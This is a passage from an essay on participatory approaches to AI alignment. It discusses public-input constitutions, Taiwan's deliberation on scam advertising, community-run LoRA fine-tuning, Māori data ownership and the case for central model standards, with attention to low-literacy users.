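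OpenAI adopted some of the changes drawn from the rankings, deferred others and rejected the rest. It did not ask the participants whether the new wording matched what they meant. The exercise was still more than symbolic, because OpenAI committed to specific changes in its rules. The participants varied in how much they used AI, so some may have been non-adopters. But the written task in English excluded most low-literacy users, and neither company's project gave those users a documented say in a released model.

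### Taiwan's deliberation on scam advertising

*AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down* (AI Frontiers, 2025), by Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang, describes a process that led to binding rules. In 2024, AI-generated advertisements with fake celebrity endorsements were defrauding people across Taiwan. The government sent 200,000 text messages at random to ask citizens what to do. A group of 447 people, matched to the population by age, education, region and occupation, then discussed the problem in groups of ten. Within months, new laws had unanimous support in parliament, and Tang writes that the scam advertisements were gone by 2025.

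Text messages reach far more people than an online survey platform does, but a recipient has to read the message and reply. About one person took part for every 450 messages sent. Matching by education gave people with little schooling a fair number of seats, although those who replied were probably more confident readers than those who did not.

Tang helped lead the policy, and no comparison shows what parliament would have done without the deliberation. The subject also suited ordinary citizens unusually well, because they could discuss fraud without knowing how an AI model works. Non-users could debate some questions about AI advice without that knowledge too, such as whether a farming service must mention the cost of a treatment.

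Taiwan's citizens made proposals rather than tuning a model, and those proposals had force because a parliament could turn them into law. Birhane and colleagues similarly argue that participation organised by private companies cannot replace democratic politics. A company can consult a representative sample of people without being accountable to any of them.

Tang wants AI developers to borrow from Community Notes, a feature of the social network X. Volunteers write corrections to posts, and a correction appears only if people who usually disagree rate it helpful. A developer could use the same test to decide which answers to reward. Like the public constitution, this would protect disagreements that show up in the ratings, but not those of people who never rate anything.

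### Unpaid work and the appearance of consent

Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warn of "participation-washing", in which an organisation presents exploitative or token involvement as genuine participation. They point out that people already do a great deal of work for AI systems, often without knowing it and rarely for pay. For example, people label photographs to prove that they are human, and their phones supply the movement data a map service uses to predict traffic.

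Sloane and colleagues recommend asking people for consent, letting them opt out and paying those who choose to contribute. These steps would make data collection fairer, but they would not give contributors authority over what their judgments change, so a developer could pay a villager well and still ignore everything she said.

Birhane and colleagues also warn that participation can make an unequal arrangement look legitimate. In the 1920s, the British Empire governed parts of Africa through local chiefs and used their involvement to justify its own rule. An AI company could similarly point to a few hundred interviews as proof that a region had approved its model. Birhane and colleagues add that invitations to participate always miss some people, typically including those with low literacy and little time. The people whose interviews were used to justify the model would then differ from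 those most likely to have trouble with it.

They also argue that cost-benefit analysis can undervalue participation, because benefits such as confidence and new skills are gradual and hard to measure. That is plausible, but some costs are also hard to see, such as the contributions that other local projects in Ghana lost.

### A model with no single community

Participatory design began in workplaces, where a union could bargain over a machine its members would use. Suresh and colleagues argue that a general-purpose model has no equivalent group, and that this sets a "participatory ceiling" on how much power any community can have over it. A teacher can say a lot about the risks of an AI tutor in her own classroom, but she has much less to go on if a developer asks whether a model used worldwide should value respect above clarity.

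Company incentives further limit how much communities can decide. A developer that shares decisions with a community may slow its work and expose itself to criticism, and it usually has no legal duty to share them. Suresh and colleagues don't think public ownership would solve the whole problem, since a university or government that built one model for everyone would also have to choose between communities.

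They propose moving participation closer to where people use the model. Organisations in a field such as health care would share data, tests and rules for that field. Each clinic and its patients would then decide whether to use an AI tool. In their hypothetical example, patient groups pool recordings of different accents to improve a medical transcription tool, so that no clinic has to collect them all. Zaber and Khene (2025), in *Beyond digital rights*, likewise argue that development projects have repeatedly shown the need to adapt technology to local conditions. But they found that most AI projects for development are in a few African countries that already have strong digital sectors, such as Kenya and Nigeria. So local control may come last to the places with the most absent users.

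A binding test before deployment would give local people authority without asking them to design a model. For example, a health ministry could refuse to buy an AI adviser unless at least 80% of low-literacy listeners can follow its answers. It would play answers to 300 such listeners and approve the model if at least 252 (84%) could repeat the steps correctly. With that pass mark, a model that only 80% of such listeners can follow would pass about one time in 20. Because the model must pass this test, low-literacy listeners could stop the purchase without outnumbering literate users, as they would have to in a pooled vote.

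Such a test needs a separate check by experts, since a developer could make answers easier to follow by leaving out important facts. It also depends on a buyer that is prepared to refuse a product that fails. Nobody buys a free chatbot on behalf of its users, so a test of one would be binding only if a law required it.

### Community-run fine-tuning

Peter and Devlin argue that alignment gives a few companies the power to decide which views their models repeat or suppress. They want to move some of that power to the people affected. In their view, public-input constitutions and diverse datasets, including PRISM, are forms of consultation, because participants cannot determine how the final model behaves.

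One way to give communities more control is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning. It leaves a model's original weights $W$ unchanged and learns a small correction from two narrow matrices, $B$ and $A$:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a typical inner width of 8, $B$ and $A$ together contain 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% of the number in $W$. A community could train its own correction, keep the training data private and license the correction to companies.

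Peter and Devlin illustrate this with two invented cases. In the first, communities train models to voice video-game characters from those communities, and can withdraw the licence if a storyline is insulting. The communities don't need to agree with each other. In the second, a chatbot informs voters. Separate models for each party could create echo chambers, so Peter and Devlin prefer central oversight, with parties and citizens involved in the design. They therefore propose deciding who controls a model according to its use, rather than decentralising all control.

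A farming adviser falls between these cases. Two districts can want different explanations without harming each other, but both need correct information about pesticides. Absent users also face greater practical obstacles than game players do. Peter and Devlin acknowledge that many communities lack the money, time or technical skill to train a correction. They suggest using text that communities have already written, but this is little help to people who rarely write.

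Universities or public funds could pay for the tools, but somebody would also have to pay for upkeep. A LoRA correction fits only one model, so the community would have to train and test it again whenever the model changed. The correction would have no effect for people who used a commercial chatbot unless the company that runs it agreed to apply the correction.

### Who owns the data

The Māori in New Zealand have kept more control over their data than most communities. Birhane and colleagues describe how, over 10 days in 2018, Māori speakers recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language, enough to build tools such as speech recognition. Companies wanted the recordings, but the community refused to share them. Its rules require any technology built from the data to primarily benefit Māori people. The community argued that outsiders' tools would otherwise shape the future of the language.

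Masakhane's more open approach lets anyone build on its work, but Birhane and colleagues say that the companies with the most computing power may profit most and give little back. If a community refuses to share its recordings with the developer of a mainstream model, however, speakers who rely on that model may get worse answers. Communities with skilled engineers can build their own tools, while others may have to choose between a poor service and giving up control of their recordings.

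A licence could let a company use the data on agreed terms. It is most effective before training, because deleting a recording afterwards does not remove what a model has learned from it. Suresh and colleagues mention systems that avoid this problem by keeping sensitive data in a separate store. The model reads from this store when it answers, and owners can withdraw their material from it. They also suggest that a union or similar body could negotiate for many contributors at once, since a developer can easily do without any single contributor.

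### When local preferences conflict

People within a community also disagree. Peter and Devlin suggest that dissenters could form a subgroup and train their own version, but each split leaves less data per group. Dividing 385 judgments equally among four subgroups would raise the margin of error for each from 5 percentage points to 10.

Some people can't safely identify themselves as a subgroup and ask for a different model. If most people in a district think a health adviser should not discuss contraception with unmarried women, a model tuned to that majority would refuse to answer these women's questions about it. They would become absent users of a model that their own community controlled. Peter and Devlin recognise that appeals to local values can justify oppression, and say that companies may still need to moderate what community-trained models produce, in which case someone outside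 the community would have to set the limits.

Local preference can also conflict with accuracy. The Indian health worker who rejected ASHABot's advice to take iron tablets on an empty stomach would probably have marked that answer as bad. If most of her colleagues agreed, tuning on their judgments would teach the bot to repeat the local advice. The body absorbs iron better on an empty stomach, but the local advice has some basis because food reduces nausea, and a patient who feels sick may stop taking the tablets. A good adviser would explain both points, but the bot would leave one out if its developer simply overruled the workers or simply followed their ratings.

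### The case for central standards

Developers have good reasons to keep one set of basic rules. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues that a public document gives staff a shared basis for training and testing, and gives outsiders something specific to criticise. Journalists can check a company's models against one rulebook much more easily than against hundreds of local ones. Improvements to a central model can also reach everyone, including communities that cannot afford to train their own.

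People who judge single answers may not see risks that appear only at scale. OpenAI notes that its participants ranked answers without considering, for example, whether a more permissive rule would help someone manipulate large numbers of voters. Suresh and colleagues, who favour local participation, concede that community-controlled tools could help people adapt models for abuse. They also acknowledge that splitting control, instead of leaving it with a central developer, makes it less clear who is responsible when a chatbot encourages someone to harm themselves.

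Critics accept much of this but deny that it entitles a company to choose the rules. Abiri argues that publishing a constitution makes a company transparent without making it accountable to the people its model affects, and that public institutions should have final authority. OpenAI itself says no single company should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone, and that one set of behaviours will probably never suit all users.

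The two sides disagree most about contested values, such as the limits of political speech. Many needs of low-literacy users are less contentious. A developer could keep its rules on weapons, fraud and medical accuracy and still let an organisation of farmers reject any version of an advisory service that its members cannot follow.
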